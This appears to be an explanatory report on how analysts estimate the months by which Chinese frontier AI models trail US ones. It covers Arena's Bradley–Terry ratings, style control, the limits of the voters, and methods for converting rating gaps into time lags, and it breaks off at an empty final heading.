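# Estimating how many months Chinese frontier AI models trail US models, from Elo-style scores and expert judgement

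## What it means for Chinese models to be months behind

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and people who follow the field often describe the gap between the two countries as the number of months Chinese models are behind. To estimate that number, someone has to choose the models, score them and convert the difference in scores into a difference in dates, and the results vary widely. The gap had "effectively closed" by spring 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. On 1 May CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier.

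The Stanford HAI and CAISI figures can both be right because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent is a difference between ratings based on public votes, while CAISI's figure is a length of time estimated from test results. A small gap in ratings can correspond to a long gap in time if ratings rise slowly. Both kinds of figure remained in use through the year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, while the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half months.

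The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. In China, the internet companies Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Seed) and Tencent compete with younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM).

### Two staircases

A country's frontier is the best score that any of its models has reached by a given date, so it stays flat until a better model is released. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between the US and Chinese frontiers. The backward lag is how long ago the US frontier first reached the best Chinese model's current level. The forward lag is the time from a US model's release until the Chinese frontier reaches that model's level.

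Some invented scores make the difference plain. Suppose the two frontiers move like this, with the last two rows a projection:

| Month | Best US score | Best Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | below 100 |
| 6 | 110 | below 100 |
| 8 | 110 | 100 |
| 9 | 130 | 100 |
| 12 | 130 | 110 |
| 16 (projected) | 130 or more | 120 |
| 20 (projected) | 130 or more | 130 |

In month 12, the best Chinese model scores 110. The US frontier reached that score in month 6, so the backward lag is six months. The best US model, at 130, dates from month 9. If Chinese developers keep adding ten points every four months, they will match it in month 20, so the forward lag is eleven months. The two lags would be equal if the two frontiers had risen along parallel straight lines. They differ here because the US gained twenty points in three months, while Chinese developers need eight months at their current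 pace to gain as much.

In symbols, write U(t) for the US frontier at date t and C(t) for the Chinese one. Then:

- backward lag at date t = t − (the earliest date s at which U(s) ≥ C(t))
- forward lag of a US model released at date r = (the earliest date s at which C(s) ≥ U(r)) − r

The backward lag can be calculated from past releases alone, but the forward lag is a forecast until the matching Chinese model arrives, when the actual lag can be measured. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it came fourteen months later, in May 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a common scale.

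The backward and forward lags can also differ in real cases. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In the same analysis, the forward lag to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from April, was about 11 months based on the Chinese trend. Someone could have cited either figure, depending on whether they wanted to calm an audience or alarm it.

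The steps cause problems even if an analyst uses only the backward lag. If the Chinese model of month 12 scored 112 instead of 110, the first US model to reach at least that level would be the 130-point model of month 9, and the lag as defined above would drop from six months to three. Counting from the closest weaker US model would still give six. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models in the same way, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, and the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is the time since each of them. scaling01 also fits a smooth line through each country's record models and measures the gap between the lines, which gave 6.1 months. That method reflects the longer trend, but its answer depends on the type of curve, and a smooth curve hides any real break in the trend.

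The backward lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a month every month until a Chinese developer releases a better model. In the example, it grows from six months in month 12 to nine in month 15, though no model has changed. The lag therefore tends to be at a low point on the day a strong Chinese model launches. An average over many days, like the one Epoch AI publishes, will usually be longer.

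### What to fix before computing anything

Anyone estimating the gap has to decide which models belong to which country, whether to count unreleased models, whether to compare the best models or typical laboratories, and which abilities the scores should cover.

A model's nationality depends on the rule used to assign it. CAISI (2025) went by where the developer is based when it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of downloadable models, uses the headquarters of the releasing organisation and calls this an imperfect proxy because it ignores the nationality of the people who did the work. Headquarters can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while a later Epoch AI table, from May 2026, lists it under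 the United States alone. The earlier table gives DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, so excluding DeepMind would remove one of the highest American scores. That could shrink the gap in points and the forward lag. It would not change the backward lag, because the best Chinese models in that table score around 145, a level OpenAI had passed months earlier.

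Most estimates, including CAISI's, count only released models because outsiders cannot test unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. Using the earlier date lengthens the forward lag by six weeks but does not change Kimi K3's backward lag, since K3 scores well below Mythos. However, if American companies routinely hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, every American date is too late, and the backward lag is too short as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

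The measured gap can depend heavily on whether one compares each country's best model or its typical laboratory. In March 2026 the ratings that Stanford HAI used, from a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, put the best US model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese model at 1,464, a gap of 39. The top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI averaged about 1,493, against 1,448 for those of ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, a gap of about 45. Including Meta, whose best model then stood at 1,335, lowers the American average to about 1,462 and the gap to 14. Whether Meta is a typical American laboratory is a judgement, and it changes the result by a factor of three. Comparing only the best models avoids that judgement but lets one company represent a whole country. That suits questions about the most dangerous or most advanced capability anyone has, but it is a poor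 guide to the breadth of an industry.

A Chinese model can trail US models by different amounts on different skills. Kimi K3 topped a public ranking for building web pages and, in scaling01's judgement, matched current US models at coding, yet on a set of hard mathematics problems it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI found its hacking skills significantly below those of the most recent leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A single figure for the lag in "AI" is therefore some weighted blend of the lags on each skill.

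### Open-weight is not the same as Chinese

Many of the figures that readers take as China's lag behind the United States measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface.

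There is good reason to treat the gap between Chinese and US models as similar to the gap between open and closed models, as people often do. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while frontier US models remain closed, so the two gaps look much alike. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats "Chinese and open model companies" as a single group of followers with less computing power than the leaders.

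Some news reports treat the lag of open-weight models as the lag of Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a lag of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models, but only for hacking skills, and AISI cautions against drawing inferences about other abilities. Openness matters to AISI for safety reasons, because once the weights are public, nobody can monitor how people use a model or take it back. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, presented the result as China's open-weight models catching up with America's frontier systems. Both models AISI reported on were Chinese, but AISI had picked them as candidates for the best open-weight model, not the best Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trailed by three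 to six months, and claims that Chinese models may fall nine months behind.

Using the gap between closed and open models to estimate the gap between the US and China overstates China's lag when the best Chinese model is closed, and understates it when the best open model is American. In the March 2026 ratings, the best Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which is closed. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5, scored 1,454, ten points lower. The US-China gap was therefore 39 points, while the closed-open gap was 49. Alibaba also keeps some models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. Kimi K3 was closed when Moonshot released it on 16 July, though Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

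A strong open model from an American company has the reverse effect. Google (Gemma), Nvidia (Nemotron), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Meta (Llama) have all published weights, and in August 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came within 7 points of the best closed model. Anyone who mistook that for a Chinese result would have thought China had nearly caught up. By Lambert and Brand's count, the best Chinese open model did not overtake the best American one until December 2024. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, but on the same index it puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. The earlier American lead in open models probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may also come from how the analysts decide that two models are level. In a later study of open-weight models, Epoch AI got four months under a lenient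 rule and six under a strict one.

By May 2026 the substitution mattered less on that index, where Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, ahead of the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1 and far ahead of OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b at 140.8. A single closed release from a Chinese company could make the substitution matter more again.

### Who uses the estimates

The US government follows estimates of the gap most closely. Its AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists decisions that officials were weighing in July 2026: how tightly to control access to the best US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American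 AI abroad. Within days of the analysis that put Kimi K3 more than four months behind, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the US lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks".

People also cite these estimates in the debate over chip exports. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said the US is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington said stricter export controls would lengthen the lead and so make it safer to slow AI development, but that no one had a clear answer when asked how long a lead would be enough.

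For these purposes, people mostly want the forward lag. Someone considering a slowdown needs to know when Chinese developers will reach the current American level, and so does a security team preparing for today's best hacking abilities to become free to download. AISI describes its four to seven months as preparation time for such teams, but that figure is a backward lag. AISI also says it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps that the best closed models made in April 2026.

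If two models always solve the tasks a company needs done, the company can choose the cheaper one, however many months separate them. On tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

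## How an arena turns votes into ratings

The ratings behind Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMSYS began as a collaboration between several universities. The site later became a company called LMArena, which then renamed itself Arena. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and in 2026 Arena put the total at more than 82 million.

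### From a prompt to a vote

A user types a question or a task, and two models answer it side by side under the labels A and B. The user then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, so voters cannot go by a model's reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count towards the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

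Arena chooses the two models in each blind battle. Under its leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each public model has roughly the same chance of appearing, except that new and leading models get extra battles. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score.

In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the results as a second source of votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts. Arena ignores the battles that users skip, so every counted vote from this source has a winner.

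Arena also discards some votes before it computes ratings. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters. One limits repeats of the most common prompts and removes about 10 percent of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name, which account for under 4 percent. Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from users whose voting looks random.

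### The Bradley–Terry fit

The next step is to turn millions of wins and losses into one number per model. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Arena still uses it. The model assigns every competitor a strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then on Arena's scale:

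P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If two models have equal ratings, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and A's chance is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, which means odds of ten to one. People call these scores Elo-style because the scale imitates the Elo ratings of chess players.

| Lead in points | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
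| 5 | 50.7% |
| 39 | 55.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

To get the ratings, Arena has to run the formula backwards, because it knows the votes and not the strengths. A computer searches for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. For each vote t, let p_t be the chance that the formula gives to model A, and let y_t be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The fit minimises this sum over all votes:

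−Σ w_t [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)]

The weight w_t is larger for models that appear rarely, so the ones Arena shows most often do not dominate the result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Each result implies a lead of 100 points, so A should be 200 points ahead of C and win 76 percent of their battles, even if the two have never met. If they then meet and A wins only 70 of 100, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results exactly. The best fit puts A about 83 points above B and B about 83 above C. Per 100 votes, that predicts 62 wins for A over B, 62 for B over C and 72 for A over C.

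A model's rating therefore depends partly on battles between other models. The 39-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview reflects how both did against the whole field, not just against each other.

### Why Arena dropped chess-style updating

Earlier versions of the site used Elo's method, which adjusts two ratings after each game and doesn't use that game again. The rule is: new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment.

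This makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes. For example, two models might start at 1,000 points, with K set to 32, and win one vote each. After the first vote, the winner has 1,016 points and the loser 984. The loser then wins the second vote, a mild upset that moves each rating by about 17.5 points, so the model that won last ends up about three points ahead. A joint fit to the same two votes rates the models as equal.

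Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A fixed version of an AI model does not change, so an old vote is as informative about it as a new one. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley–Terry fit because it estimates models' strengths better. Arena has since described the trade-off similarly, saying that a score updated after each vote adapts to changing data but never converges, while a fit to all the votes at once converges to the true strengths if they exist.

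### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, but voters often choose "tie" or "both are bad". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticises the Elo approach on these grounds, because ties make up a notable portion of human judgements. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as the ranking software library Evalica does by default. Chiang and colleagues also allow for results between a win and a loss.

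Counting a tie as half a win for each model slightly changes what a rating gap means. By the formula, a model with a 39-point lead wins 55.6 percent of decided votes, meaning those that name a winner. If the fit counted ties this way, 55.6 percent would instead be the leader's average score with ties included. With 30 ties in every 100 votes, the leader would have about 41 wins and 29 losses, or 58 percent of decided votes, which still looks like a modest lead.

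A "both are bad" vote shows that the voter found neither answer good, but the ratings lose this information. The ratings measure only which models people prefer over others, so they would stay the same if every answer on the site became equally more useful.

### The margin of error

Arena publishes each score with a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the votes. Until July 2025, it computed these intervals by redrawing the votes at random many times and refitting the ratings each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same results with far less computation.

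The width of the interval depends mostly on the number of votes. A model with 1,000 decided votes against evenly matched opponents with precisely known ratings would have a margin of roughly 22 points in either direction. Four times as many votes would halve that margin. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the software behind the leaderboards, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. In that example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, with a 95 percent interval of 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the model scored 1,098, with a wider interval of 1,082 to 1,114.

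Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the example, the Gemini preview is second by score, but its rank could be anywhere from second to sixth.

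If Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had margins as small as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the margin on the difference between them would be about 9 points. The US lead would then be between 30 and 48 points, which chance would be unlikely to explain. The true margins may have been wider, since both models joined the text leaderboard only in February 2026, the month before Stanford HAI took its data.

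### Controlling for style

People tend to vote for long, neatly formatted answers. To separate this from the quality of the content, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit: the difference in length between the two answers, and the differences in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. In place of strengths alone, the fit now has:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

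Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on voters. The arena estimates the β and γ values together. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, this method attributes some of its wins to length, which lowers its β.

The differences are proportional. For length, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, then normalises the result. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) Twenty extra tokens therefore count for far more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

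Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If normalising here means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points on Arena's scale. That is more than the gap between the best US and Chinese models in March 2026. The coefficients are from 2024, and today's may differ.

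Style control moved xAI's Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini down from 6th to 11th, and moved Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. The correction can go too far, because an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is often both longer and more accurate, and the fit cannot separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of accuracy. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

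Style control became the default in May 2025, and Stanford HAI's figures include it. Arena has since added terms to the fit in the same way to correct for other biases in the battles it creates from ordinary chats. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation.

### What the AI Index figures mean

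Stanford HAI took its scores from Arena's historical leaderboard in March 2026. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives approximate scores from the Stanford HAI report for the start of the period. The last column here shows the result of applying the formula to each gap.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap | US share of decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
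| May 2023 | GPT-4, above 1,300 | below 1,000 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% |

For the last row, (1,464 − 1,503)/400 is −0.0975, and 10 to that power is 0.799. The US model's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + 0.799), or 55.6 percent. In 100 decided votes between the two models, people would prefer the US model's answer about 56 times.

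Stanford HAI writes that the gap has "effectively closed". It notes that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best US model, and that the gap has stayed in single-digit percentages since. The first two points are good evidence that Chinese developers can match US developers on this measure. But the gap widened from five rating points in February 2025, which is within the margin of error for most pairs of models, to 39 in March 2026, which probably is not.

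The argument from single-digit percentages is weak, because a percentage of an Arena score has no meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction. The starting point is therefore a choice. Chiang and colleagues fixed one model's strength at zero, while Arena usually adds 1,000 to the fitted values so that they resemble chess ratings, and calls the conversion to that scale "a purely cosmetic transformation".

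Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 percent for the US model's lead is the 39-point gap divided by the Chinese model's score of 1,464. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the US model would still win 55.6 percent of decided votes, but its lead would be 39 divided by 464, or 8.4 percent. If Arena added 10,000 instead, the lead would be 0.3 percent.

The starting point differs in practice. In LMArena's software example, the best model of mid-2025 scored 1,124, while Stanford HAI's chart has OpenAI's best model of early 2023 at 1,322. The later score is lower because the calculations used different data and different starting points, not because models got worse. Lambert and Brand had to add 59.2 points to all Arena scores from before 19 May 2025 to make them comparable with later ones, because the scale shifted when style control became the default.

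Even with the scale's zero fixed, the percentage gap depends on which model's score you divide the point gap by. Stanford HAI gives the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. Both describe the same 49 points, apparently divided once by the higher score and once by the lower.

Percentages also make large differences look small. If the best US model is rated 1,503, a Chinese model could trail it by as much as 136 points, and lose more than two-thirds of decided votes, with a gap still under 10 percent. The top US rating rose only 13.7 percent in three years, from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026. A gap of 39 points, or 2.7 percent, is about a fifth of that rise, although how many months it represents depends on how fast ratings were rising at the time. The same objection applies to percentages of Elo-style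 ratings that analysts compute from test results.

### What voters can and cannot judge

Each vote records which of two answers a person preferred, on a prompt that person supplied. Arena sets no marking scheme. The votes are useful to a company that wants to know which chatbot its customers would like, and because the prompts are always new, developers cannot simply train their models on the answers.

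The voters are not representative of AI users, though. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. As of January 2024, 77 percent of the conversations were in English and only 5 percent in Chinese. If Chinese models do relatively better in Chinese, an overall rating based on these votes will understate how useful they are in China.

Many prompts are also too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Meta's much weaker Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53 percent on film recommendations. The more film questions people ask, the smaller the gap between the two models' overall ratings. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a ranking based on expert-level prompts. Arena says this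 ranking separates models more sharply, but only 5.5 percent of prompts qualify.

Voters also miss errors they cannot easily check. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to fact-check the answers in 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models, which took them three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

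Those mistakes made the gap between the models look smaller. GPT-4 Turbo won 81 percent of its battles against Llama-2-13B according to the voters, but 87 and 89 percent according to the two experts. On Arena's scale, the voters' figure equals a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' figures equal leads of 330 to 370. The sample was small and the models are old, so the same correction should not be applied to the 39 points. But if one country's best model is more accurate in ways that take several minutes to verify, Arena will probably understate its lead.

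Votes of this kind mostly don't measure how well a model works on its own for long periods. In the 2024 data, the average conversation had 1.3 turns and the average answer had 269 tokens. A person comparing two short answers learns little about which model could spend hours fixing a large program without supervision. In June 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for such work, Agent Arena, which relies on signs of success or failure during a task, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask for another attempt. The 39-point gap comes from the text leaderboard and includes no Agent Arena data.

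## Converting a rating gap into months

Converting a rating gap into months requires knowing when US models reached various ratings. With those dates, analysts divide the gap by the speed at which the US frontier has been rising, find the US models that score just below and just above the Chinese one, or fit a trend line to each country and compare the lines. For the 39-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview in March 2026, these methods give estimates from about four to about nine months.

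### One leaderboard, fitted once

Arena refits all the models each time it publishes a leaderboard, so an unchanged model's rating drifts. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) rated Google's best model, Gemini 3 Pro, at 1,491 on 5 December 2025, but by March its rating had fallen to 1,486. Subtracting its December rating from Opus 4.6's March rating of 1,502 gives a rise of 11 points in the US frontier, but the difference between the two models on the March board is 16.

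Changes to the rating scale cause larger errors. Lambert and Brand had to correct for a shift of 59.2 points, which equals about a year of progress at the speeds discussed below. They also never let their frontier fall, because published scores fluctuate slightly even when no model has changed.

Arena has released its leaderboard history as a dataset with a "full" part, which has every board as Arena published it, and a "latest" part, which has only the newest. To estimate a lag, it is better to use a single board from the measuring date, because one fit then covers both old and new models. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the top 30 from March 2026, is such a board. On it, the thinking version of Opus 4.6 has 1,502 points and Dola-Seed has 1,462, a gap of 40 points, compared with Stanford HAI's 39.

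The table below lists every US model in that copy that beat all earlier US models. Since neither Stanford HAI nor CodeSOTA gives the exact day, the last column counts back from March 31.

| US record model | Release | Rating | Months before 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 1,448 | 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 1,449 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 1,453 | 6.0 |
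| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 1,455 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 1,472 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1,486 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 1,502 | 1.8 |

The date in the first row is doubtful. Stanford HAI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 2025, but Epoch AI separately lists a June 2025 version, and the arena's entry may be that one. Either way, the US frontier was probably close to 1,448 by the end of March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview, dated 27 February 2025, ranks directly below Gemini 2.5 Pro on the leaderboard of 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

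### Dividing the gap by a speed

The quickest method needs only the gap and a speed:

lag = (U − C) / b

Here U and C are the best US and Chinese ratings, and b is the number of points the US frontier gains per month. The formula assumes that the US frontier rose from C to U at a steady b points a month.

Rogelberg puts GPT-4's rating at about 1,300 in May 2023. The rise from there to 1,503 in March 2026 is 203 points in 34 months, so b is roughly 6 points a month, and a gap of 39 points would equal a lag of six and a half months. Stanford HAI gives a more exact rating for GPT-4 of 1,322, which lowers b to 5.3 and lengthens the lag to more than seven months.

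Other starting dates change the result much more. The first two rows of this table use Stanford HAI's historical ratings, which may come from different fits, and the other rows use CodeSOTA's copy.

| Period | Rise of the US frontier | Points per month | Lag for a gap of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to March 2026 | 1,322 to 1,503 | 5.3 | 7.5 months |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 1,405 to 1,503 | 7.5 | 5.3 months |
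| End of March 2025 to end of March 2026 | 1,448 to 1,502 | 4.5 | 8.9 months |
| 25 March to 12 November 2025 | 1,448 to 1,455 | 0.9 | 44 months |
| 12 November 2025 to end of March 2026 | 1,455 to 1,502 | 10.3 | 3.9 months |

The second and third rows start about a month apart, but the lag in the third is over three months longer. The US frontier rose steeply between the two starting dates, and only the window that starts earlier includes that rise. An analyst who always uses "the last twelve months" will therefore see the estimate jump whenever a big release drops out of the window.

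The speed used in the conversion also has to be that of the US frontier, because the lag is measured against it. According to Arena, the average rating of its top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 almost three years later. That is around 13 points a month, which would make the lag only three months. But the top five in 2023 included models far weaker than GPT-4, so much of the rise came from other developers catching up with the leader.

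The most serious fault of this method is that a new US record immediately lengthens the estimated lag. Between 16 and 18 November 2025, Grok 4.1 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro raised the US record from 1,455 to 1,486. At 4.5 points a month, those 31 points add seven months to the estimated lag of every Chinese model. But the backward lag, which is the time since a US model first matched the current best Chinese model, grew by only two days, because the date of that match didn't change. The new records increased the distance Chinese models still had to cover, which affects the forward lag.

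### Dating the models on either side

The backward lag can be read from the release dates directly, without any speed. Find the US record models just below and just above the best Chinese rating. If the lower one came out on date d₀ with rating U₀, and the higher one on date d₁ with rating U₁, then at date t:

- longest estimate = t − d₀
- shortest estimate = t − d₁
- interpolated estimate = t − [d₀ + (d₁ − d₀) × (C − U₀)/(U₁ − U₀)]

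Dola-Seed scored 1,462, between GPT-5.1 at 1,455 and Grok 4.1 Thinking at 1,472. On 31 March 2026, those two models were 139 and 134 days old, so the lag was between 4.4 and 4.6 months. Dola-Seed's score is 7 points above GPT-5.1's, or 41 percent of the 17-point gap between the two US models. Interpolating between their release dates therefore gives 14 November, a lag of 4.5 months.

The shortest estimate is the backward lag defined at the start. The interpolation depends on US developers having improved steadily between releases. That is plausible for their internal work, but nobody outside those companies could use a model from halfway between two releases.

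This method needs US releases close together near the Chinese score, and in March there happened to be several. If Dola-Seed had scored 1,490, it would have fallen between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, and the estimate would have ranged from 1.8 to 4.4 months.

The opposite problem arises where the US frontier hardly rose for a long time. If Dola-Seed had scored 1,450, the first US model to match it would have been Sonnet 4.5, giving a lag of 6.0 months. If it had scored 1,448, the first match would have been Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving a lag of 12.2 months. A difference of two rating points, which changes the odds in a vote by about one percent, would have doubled the lag.

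### Comparing trend lines

A fitted line smooths out the steps. Draw one straight line through the dates and ratings of the US record models, u(t) = a + b × t, and another through the Chinese ones, c(t). The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, measured at the height the Chinese line has reached:

lag = (u(t) − c(t)) / b

This is similar to the formula that divides the gap by a speed, but it uses the heights of the two lines instead of the ratings of the two best models, so a single unusually good or bad release matters less.

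An ordinary least-squares line through the seven US models in the table rises 4.8 points a month and reaches 1,495 at the end of March, 7 points below Opus 4.6. CodeSOTA's copy includes six successive Chinese records, from Baidu's ERNIE-5.0-Preview at 1,450 to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Max-Preview at 1,464. A line through those six is at about 1,464 on the same date. The gap between the lines is 30 points, or 6.3 months at the US rate of increase.

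That is almost two months longer than the estimate from the neighbouring models because the US frontier rose suddenly in November 2025. It had stayed near 1,450 for most of the year, then reached 1,486 within a week. The line treats this jump as a steady climb, so it has the US passing 1,464 in late September, well before any public US model did. Moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June raises the speed from 4.8 to 7.0 points a month but shortens the lag only to 5.8 months. The lag changes less because the Chinese level is near the middle of the US data, where the line's position is most certain.

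scaling01 prefers trend lines to neighbouring models, partly because counting from the model above always gives too short a lag and counting from the model below always gives too long a one. The lines also show whether the lag is growing. It changes by 1 − (Chinese speed / US speed) months per month. The Chinese line rises about 4.2 points a month, so the lag would be growing by about an eighth of a month each month. With only four months of Chinese data, this is little better than a guess.

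A trend measured over a longer period is less affected by noise, but it can include rates of improvement that no longer hold. The best Chinese rating rose from below 1,000 in May 2023 to 1,464 in March 2026, or almost 14 points a month, against 5.3 for the US. At those rates, China would have caught up by August 2026, but no Chinese model was among the top fifteen on Arena's board of 22 November. Measured from February 2025, China gained 4.9 points a month and the US 7.5, so the gap widened. Most of China's rise from 2023 came from catching up after a very low start, and it could not continue at that speed once Chinese developers were close to the frontier.

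The analyst also has to choose a type of curve. A straight line suits arena ratings, which have no upper limit. For an index that runs from 0 to 100, scaling01 uses an S-shaped curve, because scores have to flatten as they approach the top. Neither shape allows for a sudden change of pace. scaling01 counts one clear break in the trend of AI progress in about five years, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and a more debatable one in November 2025, which falls in the middle of the data used here.

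### From rating margins to months

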